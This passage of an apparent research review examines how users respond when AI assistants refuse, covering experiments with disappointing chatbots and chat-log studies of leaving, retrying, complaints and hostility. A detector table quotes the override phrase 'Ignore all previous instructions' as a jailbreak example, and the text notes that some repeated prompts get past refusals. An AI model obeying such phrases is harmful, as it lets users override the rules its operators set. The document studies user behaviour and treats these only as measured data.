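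The remaining explanation is that the user may treat the refusal like a web search that found nothing and try other words, without any social response. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Wang and Balog, 2022) studied 150 conversations with five chatbots that recommended films, music or travel. When a chatbot failed to understand, persistent users typically rephrased the request, then simplified it and then gave up. Participants had instructions to continue until they received a suitable recommendation, so the study shows how people persist but not how many would choose to. The chatbots also misunderstood requests rather than refusing them, which gave users less reason to feel slighted.

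### Results that would separate the explanations

The table compares what each explanation predicts. Each row assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Comparison | Expectancy violations | Reactance | Frustration | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who value the assistant, against users who do not | Those who value it become warmer than before; the others become colder | Those who value it may be less hostile, but not warmer than before | No difference if they need the answer equally | No difference in tone |
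| Expected refusal, against unexpected refusal | The expected refusal provokes less | The expected refusal provokes less if the user no longer feels free to ask | The expected refusal provokes less | No difference in tone |
| Refusal without a reason, against refusal with a clear reason | The value of the assistant affects the reply more when there is no reason | Depends on how controlling each one sounds | Little difference | A clear reason helps the user choose new words |
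| Urgent need and no alternative, against mild need and several alternatives | More courtesy | More pressure if the freedom matters more | More hostility | More attempts |

Expectancy violations theory would gain the most support if the predictions in the first and third rows hold. The third follows from the theory's claim that reward valence matters most when behaviour is ambiguous. A bare "I can't help with that" could reflect a fault, a rule or a suspicion about the user, and someone who values the assistant is more likely to assume a fault.

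The second row is weaker support for the theory because three of the four explanations can predict the same result. But if expected refusals provoked users as much as unexpected ones, that would count against the theory, and some evidence suggests they might. In their 2016 study of computer agents, Burgoon and colleagues found that unexpected bad behaviour produced no worse outcomes than expected bad behaviour.

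Ammari and colleagues report a similar result for ChatGPT. They modelled how many messages each student sent each week. A rise of one standard deviation in stated limitations went with about 12 fewer interactions the following week, compared with about 9 fewer for a similar rise in wrong or inconsistent answers. The refusals they classed as expected were therefore followed by at least as large a drop in use as the errors they classed as surprises. However, refusals and wrong answers differ in many ways besides surprise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expectation.

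Nahar and colleagues compared refusals of the same kind between people who got two refusals in 18 questions and people who got four. The two groups rated unexplained refusals almost identically (1.23 and 1.24 out of 5). Four refusals may have been too few for people to start expecting them, and participants could not reply. Like the other two studies, this one did not test whether expected refusals lead to a less hostile next message.

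### How an assistant differs from a human partner

Even a user who is almost sure of another refusal may reword the question, whatever they feel about the assistant, because another attempt takes only seconds. Nor does it risk damaging a friendship, as asking a friend for the same favour five times can. If an answer would save the programmer ten minutes and another attempt takes ten seconds, trying again is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than 10 in 600, or about 1.7%.

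A user can also start a new conversation, usually without the earlier exchange in the model's input. Some assistants keep memories between conversations, and a provider can suspend an account for abuse, but an assistant will usually be just as helpful to someone who insulted it the day before. This weakens the reason to expect Ines to compensate, because she doesn't have to be polite to keep the assistant's help, however much she values it.

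Many users may also think there is nobody to offend. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), participants judged scenes in which people and robots were polite or rude to each other. When asked about politeness reciprocity in general, they mostly objected that robots have no feelings that would justify it. However, many preferred robots that were polite to polite people over robots that were polite to rude people. These judgments were about how robots should treat people, so they are only indirect evidence of how people treat machines, but they suggest that people can apply social rules to a particular encounter even if they reject them in principle.

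A user who doesn't think the assistant can be offended has little reason to apologise after a refusal, and perhaps little reason to feel slighted. If most refused users simply reword the question in the same tone, the theory might still be right about how people treat partners, because these users may not see the assistant as a partner. To check this, researchers could ask users before the refusal how they see the assistant, then test the predictions separately for those who see it as a partner.

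## Experiments with machines that disappoint their users

Burgoon extended expectancy violations theory to machines on the assumption that people treat them as social partners. In a 2016 experiment, Burgoon and colleagues had people work on a decision task with either a human partner or an embodied agent, a computer character with a face or body. The agents took several forms, so that some met people's expectations and others exceeded or fell short of them. The researchers measured how people judged their partner, how much the partner influenced them and how accurately they recalled information.

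People found agents that were better than expected more attractive to work with than any other partner, including the humans. But contrary to the theory, people judged unexpectedly bad agents no worse than agents that were as bad as expected.

One possible reason is that the researchers varied the agent's form, which people see from the start and may get used to before they give their ratings. The result may not apply to refusals, which can interrupt a conversation that was going well. Measures of influence and recall go beyond people's opinions of the agent, but they don't show how people spoke to an agent that had disappointed them.

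### The same machine under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of an expectation by keeping the machine the same and changing what they tell people about it. Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021) did this with 175 participants in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*. Everyone chatted with a computer program, but the researchers told some of them it was a human. The program also had two versions, one better at conversation than the other.

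People expected more when they thought they were talking to a human, and their expectations affected their evaluation beyond the effect of the program's performance. A summary from Grimes's university, *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction?* (Bauer College of Business, 2021), reports that violated expectations affected evaluations more strongly than met expectations did. Low expectations also appeared to soften the effect of a disappointing conversation.

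Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, found a similar effect in a laboratory experiment with a chatbot that offered emotional support. They labelled the chatbot an expert or a non-expert, and it gave either generic feedback or feedback that responded to what the person had said. People preferred the responsive feedback whatever the label. When the feedback was generic, they rated the "expert" worse than the "non-expert" and felt that their emotions were less recognised.

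A stock refusal resembles generic feedback because it uses the same words whatever the user has written. An assistant promoted as an expert might therefore lose more goodwill than other assistants by giving a stock refusal. But the word "expert" changes what people think they are owed as well as what they predict, so they could have given lower ratings because they felt entitled to better, not because they were surprised. Both experiments measured people's judgements but not their later behaviour.

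In *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, Lew and Walther (2022) measured people's expectations before trying to violate them. In a pilot study, 97 people in the United States rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, what they would expect of a salesperson and of a chatbot on a shopping website. They expected the chatbot to respond less to them as individuals (4.26 against 5.76) but to reply faster (5.63 against 5.17). The researchers therefore predicted that a chatbot whose replies fitted the conversation would pleasantly surprise people, who would rate it above a human who gave the same replies. They also predicted that people would rate a slow chatbot below an equally slow human, because the chatbot's delay would be an unpleasant surprise.

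In the main experiment, another 258 people watched a simulated chat between a customer and a representative of an online shoe shop. The researchers described the representative as either an employee or a chatbot, and each reply took either 8 or 40 seconds. The customer had moved to Singapore and could not find shoes in size 10E. In one version, the representative could not see the stock for Singapore and did not know whether a 10E was available. In the other, the representative could not see the stock for every region and told the customer to try the local team.

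Neither prediction held. Replies that were both fast and specific earned the highest ratings for competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, whether the representative was labelled human or chatbot. Competence, for example, averaged 5.13 out of 7 for these replies and about 4 for the other three combinations of speed and relevance. The label affected only likeability, which people rated higher for the human than for the chatbot (4.06 against 3.30) regardless of how either behaved.

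In both versions the customer asks for something the representative cannot provide, so the exchange is much like a refusal for lack of ability. The experiment suggests that users will respond better to a quick refusal that refers to the details of their request than to a slow or general one.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the theory because participants watched somebody else's disappointment and rated the two styles of reply only about half a point apart in relevance (4.96 against 4.42). Lew and Walther also point out that 8 seconds may already be slow for a chatbot. They published in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. People today probably expect a chatbot to follow what they write, so an irrelevant reply might surprise them more.

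The results of Grimes and Rheu are stronger evidence on this point, because their participants talked to the machine themselves and the researchers directly changed the participants' expectations of it. An unexpected failure probably lowers people's opinion of a machine more than an expected one, but this doesn't establish that it also makes their next message colder.

### Customers who are already angry

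Customer service is a useful comparison because people come to it with a problem and often leave without a solution. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments in which people imagined buying a camera and then chatted with a customer service bot. The bot was either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which called itself "I" and usually had a face. To make some participants angry, the researchers gave them a story with extra delays, time on hold and transfers between employees. In most chats, the bot left the problem unsolved and promised that a representative would be in touch.

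In an experiment with 197 usable participants, angry people gave Jamie an average of 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. Calm people rated the two about equally. In another experiment, with 171 participants, angry people were also less willing to buy the camera after talking to Jamie (2.73 against 3.57 out of 7).

Crolic and colleagues propose that a humanlike bot raises expectations that it then fails to meet. People expected more of Jamie than of the automated centre before the chat (5.50 against 4.94) but judged the two bots' performance about the same afterwards. Angry and calm people were similarly disappointed, yet only the angry ones penalised the company. Expectancy violations theory does not account separately for the mood someone arrives in, and this evidence suggests it may need to. The mood also has to be anger, since people given a sad story instead were more satisfied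 with Jamie than with the automated centre.

This suggests that if the programmer with the frozen Python process has already lost an hour of work, they may punish the assistant for a refusal that would barely bother another user.

The last experiment changed expectations directly. All 302 participants read the story that was meant to make them angry. Before the chat, half also read a warning that the bot would do its best but some situations were too complex for it, so "please don't get your hopes too high". The table gives average scores out of 7. The shortfall is the person's expectation minus their later assessment of the bot, so a negative number means the bot did better than expected.

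| Bot and introduction | Expectation | Shortfall | Rating of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated centre, no warning | 4.53 | 0.35 | 4.63 |
| Automated centre, warning | 3.83 | −0.14 | 4.25 |
| Jamie, no warning | 5.34 | 1.63 | 3.90 |
| Jamie, warning | 3.73 | −0.33 | 4.32 |

People rated the company lower after talking to Jamie than after talking to the automated centre, but only if they hadn't read the warning. This is good evidence that inflated expectations caused the lower ratings. But if all that mattered was how far the bot fell short of expectations, people who read the warning should have rated the company highest, because the bot slightly exceeded theirs. They rated it a little lower than people who met the automated centre without a warning, although that difference may be due to chance. A warning seems to undo the harm done by inflated expectations, but not to make people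 like poor service.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) suggests that describing an agent in terms that convey competence may attract new users, but they may then abandon it unless a more modest description soon replaces the first.

All four camera experiments measured ratings and intentions. The closest they came to measuring behaviour was asking people whether they would look for another company to buy from. Participants typed some messages to the bot, but the researchers used the opening message to screen out people who weren't paying attention.

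Crolic and colleagues also studied real messages from 461,689 sessions with a mobile phone company's chatbot in 2016 and 2017. They counted angry words and how often customers used the chatbot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person. Among customers who wrote angrily, those who used the name gave lower ratings. Only 7.5% of sessions had a rating, and angry customers were slightly less likely to leave one.

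The researchers mainly used anger to predict the ratings, but testing reciprocity requires finding out what made customers angry. A further analysis suggested that the anger came partly from the exchange, including its length and how consistently the chatbot understood the customer. This is some evidence that people turn hostile in response to a machine's failures. However, angry customers may write messages that are harder for a chatbot to understand, so the anger could have caused the failures instead.

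*Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden, 2023) reports three experiments on service failures in which customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed than when a human employee did. Customers felt mainly frustration. They thought the chatbot had no intentions, so they did not hold it responsible. If refused users reason the same way, their opinion of the company may predict their reply better than their opinion of the assistant does.

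Pavone and colleagues suggest that a humanlike appearance might lead customers to blame the company less, which seems to contradict the results with Jamie. Both could be true if a human face helps with people who become frustrated during the chat but backfires with people who were angry before it began. Humanlike features also encouraged customers to try to solve the problem and to calm themselves down. A refused user who tries to solve the problem would probably reword the request, which shows neither warmth nor coldness, as with the student's interview question.

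### People who comfort a failing chatbot

One experiment scored what people wrote to a chatbot after it made errors. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, recruited 244 people online to label 20 images with a chatbot's help, such as deciding whether one showed a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested a label, the participant chose one, and the pair succeeded only if both were right. The chatbot was correct on the first 12 images and wrong on the last 8. By then participants had good reason to rely on it, so the errors were probably unexpected.

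The chatbot then apologised, explained itself over four rounds of conversation and promised to do better. It blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours. The researchers varied whether it was called Jamie or AI-Bot-002, whether it expressed feelings such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis. They scored all 976 of the participants' messages for emotional support, from 1 to 9. Messages that ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings ("That's not true!") scored from 1 to 3. Messages that offered limited support, such as "That's okay, don't worry. We all make mistakes.", scored from 4 to 6.

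Each of the three humanlike features increased support. The researchers report the averages as logarithms. Converted back, the typical score was about 1.7 for the chatbot with none of the features and 4.4 for the one with all three. People also said they were fairly willing to help the chatbot in practical ways, such as correcting a wrong label (3.94 out of 5 on average), and more so when it expressed feelings. Unlike the comforting messages, this measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

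People comforted chatbots that had failed them, which could be compensation, but they may just have been matching the chatbots' tone, as with a kind reply to a friendly refusal. The chatbots that received the most kindness also behaved most warmly, with apologies, sadness and emojis. The plainest chatbot failed without much warmth and received almost no support, perhaps partly because it expressed few feelings for anyone to respond to.

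The experiment also lacks two comparisons that a test of compensation needs. The chatbot made the same errors in every condition, so the experiment can't show how people would have written to one that made none. The researchers also scored only messages sent after the errors, so they could not tell whether anyone became warmer than before. The experiment does show that some people will comfort a chatbot that has failed them, even after being told plainly that it is an AI.

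Users are most likely to extend this kindness to an assistant that admits a weakness when it refuses. Participants said that they comforted the chatbot because they sympathised with its situation or because it seemed human. If an assistant apologises for being unable to open an image, the user can sympathise and may be able to help, perhaps by describing the image. A refusal on ethical grounds is unlikely to prompt the same kindness, because it presents the user's request as the problem rather than a difficulty the assistant is having.

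A refusal also leaves the user worse off than the mislabelled images did, because the programmer needs the command, while the participants had no personal use for the labels.

Students' ChatGPT histories offer some support for the value of an apology. Ammari and colleagues found that apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use the following week more strongly than any kind of completed task did. They attribute this to students' satisfaction at seeing a failed exchange put right, as when a student points out a wrong answer and receives a correction. But students who point out errors may already be more committed users, and their persistence could explain both the apologies and the increased use. The finding also concerns apologies that come with a repair, which a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" does not provide.

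### Errors and refusals

A wrong command and a refusal both leave the programmer with a frozen process, and both are negative violations if the programmer expected a working answer. But unlike a wrong command, which looks like a mistake, "I can't help with that" looks like a decision. People usually resent a deliberate slight more than an accident, so experiments with faulty machines may underestimate the hostility that refusals provoke.

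However, people may be slow to see a machine's actions as deliberate. Lew and Walther cite earlier research in which uncooperative humans annoyed people more than uncooperative robots did. A refusing assistant is more like an uncooperative robot than like one that makes mistakes, and the milder reaction to robots fits the finding by Pavone and colleagues that customers see no intentions behind a chatbot's failures.

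A user's experience may also affect how deliberate a refusal looks. Ammari and colleagues describe research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) on nonsensical replies from ChatGPT. People with a background in computer science or long experience with language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as deliberate and found it uncanny. A programmer might likewise attribute a refusal to a clumsy filter, while a newcomer might feel that the assistant had judged them.

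None of the experiments above responded to the same request with an error for some users and a refusal for others. The closest comparison is in the student histories, where use dropped at least as much after ChatGPT stated a limitation as after it gave a wrong answer. Ammari and colleagues explain that a student can correct a wrong answer but has nothing to correct when ChatGPT declines before attempting the task. Their explanation does not refer to intentions.

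An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving users a wrong answer, a refusal that cites a fault, or a refusal that cites a rule, and then comparing the warmth of their next message with that of their earlier ones. If the appearance of a decision provokes users, the refusal that cites a rule should draw the coldest replies. If having nothing to correct provokes them, both refusals should draw colder replies than the wrong answer.

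## Chat logs: leaving, asking again and escalating

Most experiments with disappointing machines collected people's ratings, while chat logs record what users did next. Simply comparing users who were refused with those who were answered is misleading, because models refuse risky requests more often and people who send risky requests tend to write less afterwards whatever the reply. With the open model Koala-13b, Kireyev found that users who sent risky prompts were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what they had asked reduced the difference to about 3 points.

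### A natural experiment

The adjustment relies on chance differences between a model's replies to the same prompt, as with the cartoon synopsis. Kireyev used such differences in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M to estimate the effect of a refusal, in five steps:

1. Keep the conversations whose first message scores above 0.01 for risk on OpenAI's moderation system. Harmless prompts score almost zero, so this selects the kind of prompt that models sometimes refuse.
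2. Have a language model label the first reply as a refusal or an answer.
3. Record whether the user re-engaged, meaning that they sent another message in the same conversation. Even a blank message counts.
4. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings.
5. For one model at a time, compare re-engagement after refusals with re-engagement after answers to similar prompts.

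The simplest comparison pairs each refused prompt with an answered one that has nearly the same embedding and risk score. In one pair, both conversations are with the model Vicuna-13b and open with the same request for a violent version of the speech "that gangsters give to their younger brothers". The user left after the model refused in one conversation and carried on after it complied in the other.

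Matching prompts on the risk score alone works badly. It paired a request for "a python code to destroy world" with an exam question about the facial nerve, and the people who sent those prompts probably had little in common. Also matching them on meaning avoids such pairs but discards most of the data. Vicuna-13b refused 537 risky prompts, and only 61 of them had a close enough match.

Kireyev's main estimates therefore use every conversation. One statistical model predicts the chance that a user will re-engage after an answer to a given prompt, and another predicts the chance that the assistant will refuse that prompt. Let *Y* be 1 if the user re-engaged and 0 if not, *m* the predicted chance of re-engagement after an answer, and *e* the predicted chance of a refusal. The estimated effect of a refusal is

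[sum of (*Y* − *m*) over refused conversations − sum of (*Y* − *m*) × *e*/(1 − *e*) over answered conversations] ÷ number of refused conversations.

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second uses the conversations where users did get an answer to correct for errors in *m*. The weight *e*/(1 − *e*) gives more influence to answered prompts that the assistant was likely to refuse. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either *m* or *e* is.

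For example, in one of the refused conversations with the cartoon prompt, *m* was 0.293 and the user did not write again, so the conversation contributes −0.293. In the answered conversation, *m* was 0.371 and *e* was 0.497, which gives a weight of about 0.99. That user did not write again either, so the conversation contributes about +0.37. The two contributions largely cancel out, which is reasonable because both users stopped. Over all 36,410 conversations with that version of GPT-4, the formula gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

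The estimate would be wrong if the embedding and risk score missed some feature of prompts that made the model more likely to refuse and was also more common among users who were about to leave anyway. For six of the 13 most precise results, that feature would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts to overturn the finding. A smaller difference in odds could overturn the other seven.

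The method also requires a model that refuses some prompts and answers comparable ones. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, so predictably that there were too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The results therefore mostly describe refusals of borderline requests. These refusals probably surprise users more than refusals of requests that a model almost always declines.

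### How many users stop writing

Kireyev analysed 19 pairings of a model with a set of conversations, 13 of which gave estimates precise enough for the main results. Refusals reduced re-engagement by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of the 13, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero in the other six.

The table shows the seven losses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are approximate. They come from dividing each loss by the proportion of expected re-engagement it represents. Kireyev reports these proportions in a check on labelling errors.

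| Model and conversations | Expected to write again after an answer | Wrote again after a refusal | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky sample) | 34% | 17% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky sample) | 28% | 14% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 30% | 18% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky sample) | 31% | 21% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) |
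| GPT-4o (WildChat, general traffic) | 18% | 10% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 30% | 22% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky sample) | 10% | 7% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |

Most of these users would have stopped after one message even if the assistant had answered. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about 83% stopped after a refusal, but 66% would have stopped anyway. The refusal therefore accounts for about a fifth of the departures with that model, and about 3% of those with GPT-4o in the risky sample.

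The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model on the same website in overlapping months. The drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample that Kireyev had deliberately filled with risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends partly on who the users are. Expectancy violations theory could explain this if people in the risky sample were more used to refusals and so less surprised by them.

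However, the contrast is weaker than it looks. The analysis of general traffic also used only prompts above the risk threshold. People in the risky sample were less likely to continue even without a refusal, so refusals had less room to reduce re-engagement. Of those who would otherwise have continued, refusals drove away 42% in general traffic and 29% in the risky sample. The confidence intervals also overlap.

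The loss also shrank across the three older versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8. Users may have learned to expect refusals, since the November 2023 version refused 16% of risky prompts, compared with 4% for the March version. But the intervals overlap here too, and the users and the wording of the refusals may also have changed.

The six results with no clear effect differ in how large a loss they rule out. The intervals for Koala-13b and for GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample include losses of 6 and 11 points, respectively. GPT-4o-mini in general traffic lost about 1 point, and at most 2.4. GPT-4.1-mini lost 0.2 points, but a large loss was impossible because only about 2% of its users would have continued after an answer.

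Some of GPT-4.1-mini's users may have been automated scripts, which don't take offence at a refusal. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* traces WildChat's later spikes in traffic to prompts built from templates, such as instructions to translate a text or label the names in it. These prompts make up 39% of the whole dataset. The GPT-4.1-mini conversations date from April to July 2025, within the affected period, and about 20,000 of them came from about 1,000 internet addresses.

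The result for the base version of Llama-13b, which was not trained as a chat assistant, is also close to zero. Kireyev suggests that refusals may put users off only when the model has had safety training. One model is weak evidence for this, especially since the estimate changed from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 2.4 when a different classifier labelled the refusals. Six of the seven losses in the table remained clear under the second classifier, but Vicuna-13b's did not.

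The last of the six, GPT-3.5 Turbo, has the only sizeable positive estimate. Its users were 8.2 percentage points more likely to write again after a refusal, but the interval runs from −5.9 to 22.2 because a few persistent users sent many of the messages. When Kireyev matched only prompts from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points.

### Short and long refusals

Kireyev also compared short and long refusals. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the cutoff was the median length, 349 characters or roughly 60 words. Short refusals reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points (8.0 to 25.2) and long ones by 9.6 (4.5 to 14.6).

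Users who leave after a curt refusal may be reciprocating its coldness. But a longer refusal may also offer an alternative or general information, which gives the user something to reply to. The shortest refusals may also be responses to different kinds of request than the longer ones. The two intervals also overlap.

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern. Re-engagement was 14.3 points higher after the shorter half of its refusals (62 characters or fewer) and almost unchanged after the longer half, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Length alone therefore does not seem to determine whether people leave.

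### What the remaining users write

Across the 13 main combinations, the models refused 22,242 opening prompts. Users sent another message in 3,046 of those conversations (about 14%) and sent nothing more in the rest.

Kireyev had a language model sort the 3,046 messages, along with 2,000 messages that followed answers. The table leaves out blank messages, which made up 13.0% of the messages after refusals and 0.7% of those after answers.

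| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, closing or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

In the first row, most people try again after a refusal, but the percentage is even higher after an answer. The category also covers different behaviour in the two cases, because after an answer it includes ordinary refinements, such as asking for a shorter version of a poem. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user received 20 themes for a summer camp and asked for 20 more. Comparing the two percentages therefore cannot show whether a refusal causes someone to retry.

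The percentages also exclude everyone who left. Out of every 1,000 refused conversations:

- 863 ended with the refusal
- 69 continued with another attempt at the request
- 23 continued with escalation
- 18 continued with a blank message
- 12 continued with a new topic
- 10 continued with a complaint
- 5 continued with thanks, small talk or something else.

Escalation made up three times as large a share of messages after refusals as after answers, partly because more users left after refusals. Suppose the shares in the table applied to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. About 14% of its users wrote again after a refusal, and about 28% would have done so after an answer. Escalation would then follow about 2.4% of refusals and 1.8% of answers, and complaints would follow about 1.0% of refusals and 0.3% of answers.

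That rough calculation suggests more clearly that refusals increase complaints than that they increase escalation. The calculation combines figures from different models, and Kireyev did not match these messages by prompt, so some of the remaining difference may come from the kind of person who sends prompts that models refuse.

Many attempts to get round a model's rules also begin before it has refused anything. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, grouped WildChat users' story prompts into series of edits to the same original. In 83% of the series that contained a jailbreak, the opening prompt was already a jailbreak. These users seem to have expected a refusal and prepared for it.

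A further message does not mean that the user is satisfied. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported that 30.0% of their conversations with follow-up messages had failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single exchange. Kireyev points out that most messages after a refusal make the same request again, so the loss of satisfied users is probably at least as large as the loss of re-engagement.

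### Asking again in a new conversation

A user who sends nothing more may have started again elsewhere. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 94% of the story prompts they could link to an earlier version were in a different conversation from that version. Studying one conversation at a time would miss nearly all of these revisions.

Deshmukh and colleagues also compared what the same users did after refusals and after answers to sensitive prompts. After a refusal, 17% of their next prompts repeated the earlier text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. This is better evidence that refusals lead people to ask again, because it tracks users across conversations and compares each user's behavior after a refusal with their own behavior after an answer. It counts only repeats of the same text, so it misses reworded requests.

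For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. The programmer needed only a 1.7% chance of success to make another ten-second attempt worthwhile, so it makes sense that some people keep trying.

The 8% who repeated a prompt after an answer show that people also resend prompts for reasons other than a refusal. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, describe a WildChat user who returned to one story about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations, changing details each time. They argue that many such users enjoy reading endless variations. A repeated prompt is therefore weak evidence of a refusal unless the log includes the model's reply.

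It is hard to tell which conversations come from the same person, because one person may use several internet addresses and several people may share a popular prompt. Deshmukh and colleagues treated addresses that sent nearly identical story prompts as one user, which could count strangers who had copied the same text as one person.

Repeated prompts also complicate Kireyev's results. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs were two conversations from the same address. If someone abandons a refused conversation and continues another in which the same prompt worked, the method records a loss even though they are still using the assistant.

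Pairs of prompts from the same user do not explain the whole effect. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, matching only prompts from different users increased the estimated loss from 11.9 to 27.6 points, although the prompts in these pairs were less alike. But these users could also have started new conversations. The estimates measure how many people left a conversation, and the number who gave up on the request or the assistant must be smaller.

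### Feedback on refusals and on poor answers

Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about equally rare among replies that drew negative feedback, replies that drew positive feedback and replies chosen at random. They compared 1,000 replies of each kind from each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. If refusals especially annoyed users, they should have been more common among the replies that drew negative feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that users tend to give feedback on poor answers rather than on refusals.

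That is true of the total amount of feedback, because refusals are rare, but it does not mean that users mind a refusal less than a poor answer. If refusals make up about the same share of criticised replies as of all replies, a refusal is about as likely to be criticised as the average reply.

A moderate difference would also have been hard to detect, because each LMSYS-Chat-1M group contained only about 25 refusals and each WildChat group fewer than 10. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On 109 conversations that they had labelled by hand, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out actually contained feedback. This method also could not capture the reactions of users who left without replying.

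The result is compatible with Kireyev's finding that complaints made up a much larger share of messages after refusals, because the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing as negative feedback, and users often rephrase after ordinary answers, whereas Kireyev's complaints exclude retries and all follow risky prompts.

Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request. If a user expected a refusal, the answer would be a positive violation and the praise would be reciprocity. However, some of the praise appeared intended to encourage the model to keep complying, so it is not a reliable sign of warmth.

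### Comparing the logs with the predictions

Leaving, which can be a form of reciprocity, is the most common outcome. The seven losses show that refusals cause some people to leave a conversation, but not that these people felt surprised or slighted.

The chat logs show little sign of compensation. Even if every message of thanks or small talk were an attempt to restore cooperation, there would be only about 3 for every 1,000 refused conversations. But Ines's apologetic message would have counted as a retry, because Kireyev's categories are based on what users wanted, not how politely they asked. To look for compensation, researchers would need to score the retries for warmth.

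*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* finds that hostility, which the categories also miss, is more likely after a refusal.

The search explanation fits the users who stayed, since most of them tried the same request again. A simple version of it also predicts that refused users will write again more often than users who got an answer, because they still lack what they came for. But in seven of the 13 cases, refused users wrote again less often within the same conversation. Some may have started a new conversation instead, which could account for part of the difference and probably does for story prompts.

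These comparisons leave out most over-refusals because the moderation score is almost zero for harmless prompts. The question about the Python process, for example, would probably not have qualified. The prompts are all in English, and the models date from 2023 to mid-2025. The users were also unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* finds that WildChat's users most resemble the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, who do more programming and creative writing than occasional users.

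A user's history could serve as a rough proxy for what they expected. Someone who got an answer to a prompt an hour ago has more reason to be surprised by a refusal than someone who has just had three refusals in a row. The linked prompts Deshmukh and colleagues assembled could support that comparison. Reward valence would be harder to infer, because frequent use might mean someone values the assistant or only that it was free.

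## Chat logs: hostility and dispute after a refusal

An audit of about 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M found that the odds of a hostile message roughly double after a refusal. Unlike Kireyev, the auditors looked for hostile messages directly. However, much of what they counted as hostility is not an attack on the assistant.

### Two ways of detecting hostility

The auditors' first detector is a list of text patterns in eight categories. The table gives an example match for each category and the share of all user messages that matched that category.

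| Category | Example | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Common swear words | 0.79% |
| Aggressive demands | "Stop apologizing" | 0.45% |
| Sexual requests | "Write an erotic story" | 0.45% |
| Jailbreaks | "Ignore all previous instructions" | 0.43% |
| Insults | "You are useless" | 0.086% |
| Threats | "I will unplug you" | 0.023% |
| Hatred of a group | Slurs | 0.010% |
| Manipulation | "I'm a doctor, so tell me" | 0.002% |

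The student who called ChatGPT a "dumbass" after it declined to compare two pages would have matched the insult category. But many ordinary messages also match one of the categories. A question that ends with "yes or no?" counts as an aggressive demand, and a request for a story can count as profanity if one of the characters swears.

The second detector is the set of labels from OpenAI's moderation system that comes with the conversations. The auditors used its labels for harassment and hate, which indicate whether a text is toxic but not whom it is aimed at. The two detectors rarely marked the same messages. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

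The auditors then had a language model judge samples of the marked messages. A match to the word list counted as genuine only if the user was addressing the assistant in their own voice and doing what the category describes. About 38% of the sampled matches met this standard, including 82% of those for jailbreaks but only 12% of those for profanity. An auditor who read 55 of the profanity matches accepted 16%. Of the messages that only the moderation system had marked, 8% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked for toxic content, such as a racist story.

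Moderation systems also make obvious mistakes. Researchers who read hundreds of flagged conversations in 2024 disagreed with the system in 8% of them. In one case, the system flagged a programmer who asked how to remove "these children", meaning parts of a web page.

After correcting for false matches, the auditors estimated that users mistreat the assistant in 0.90% of their messages. The true figure may be higher, because one auditor read 29 messages that neither detector had marked and found mistreatment in four. All four were attempts to obtain forbidden or sexual content, not insults.

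### What doubled odds mean

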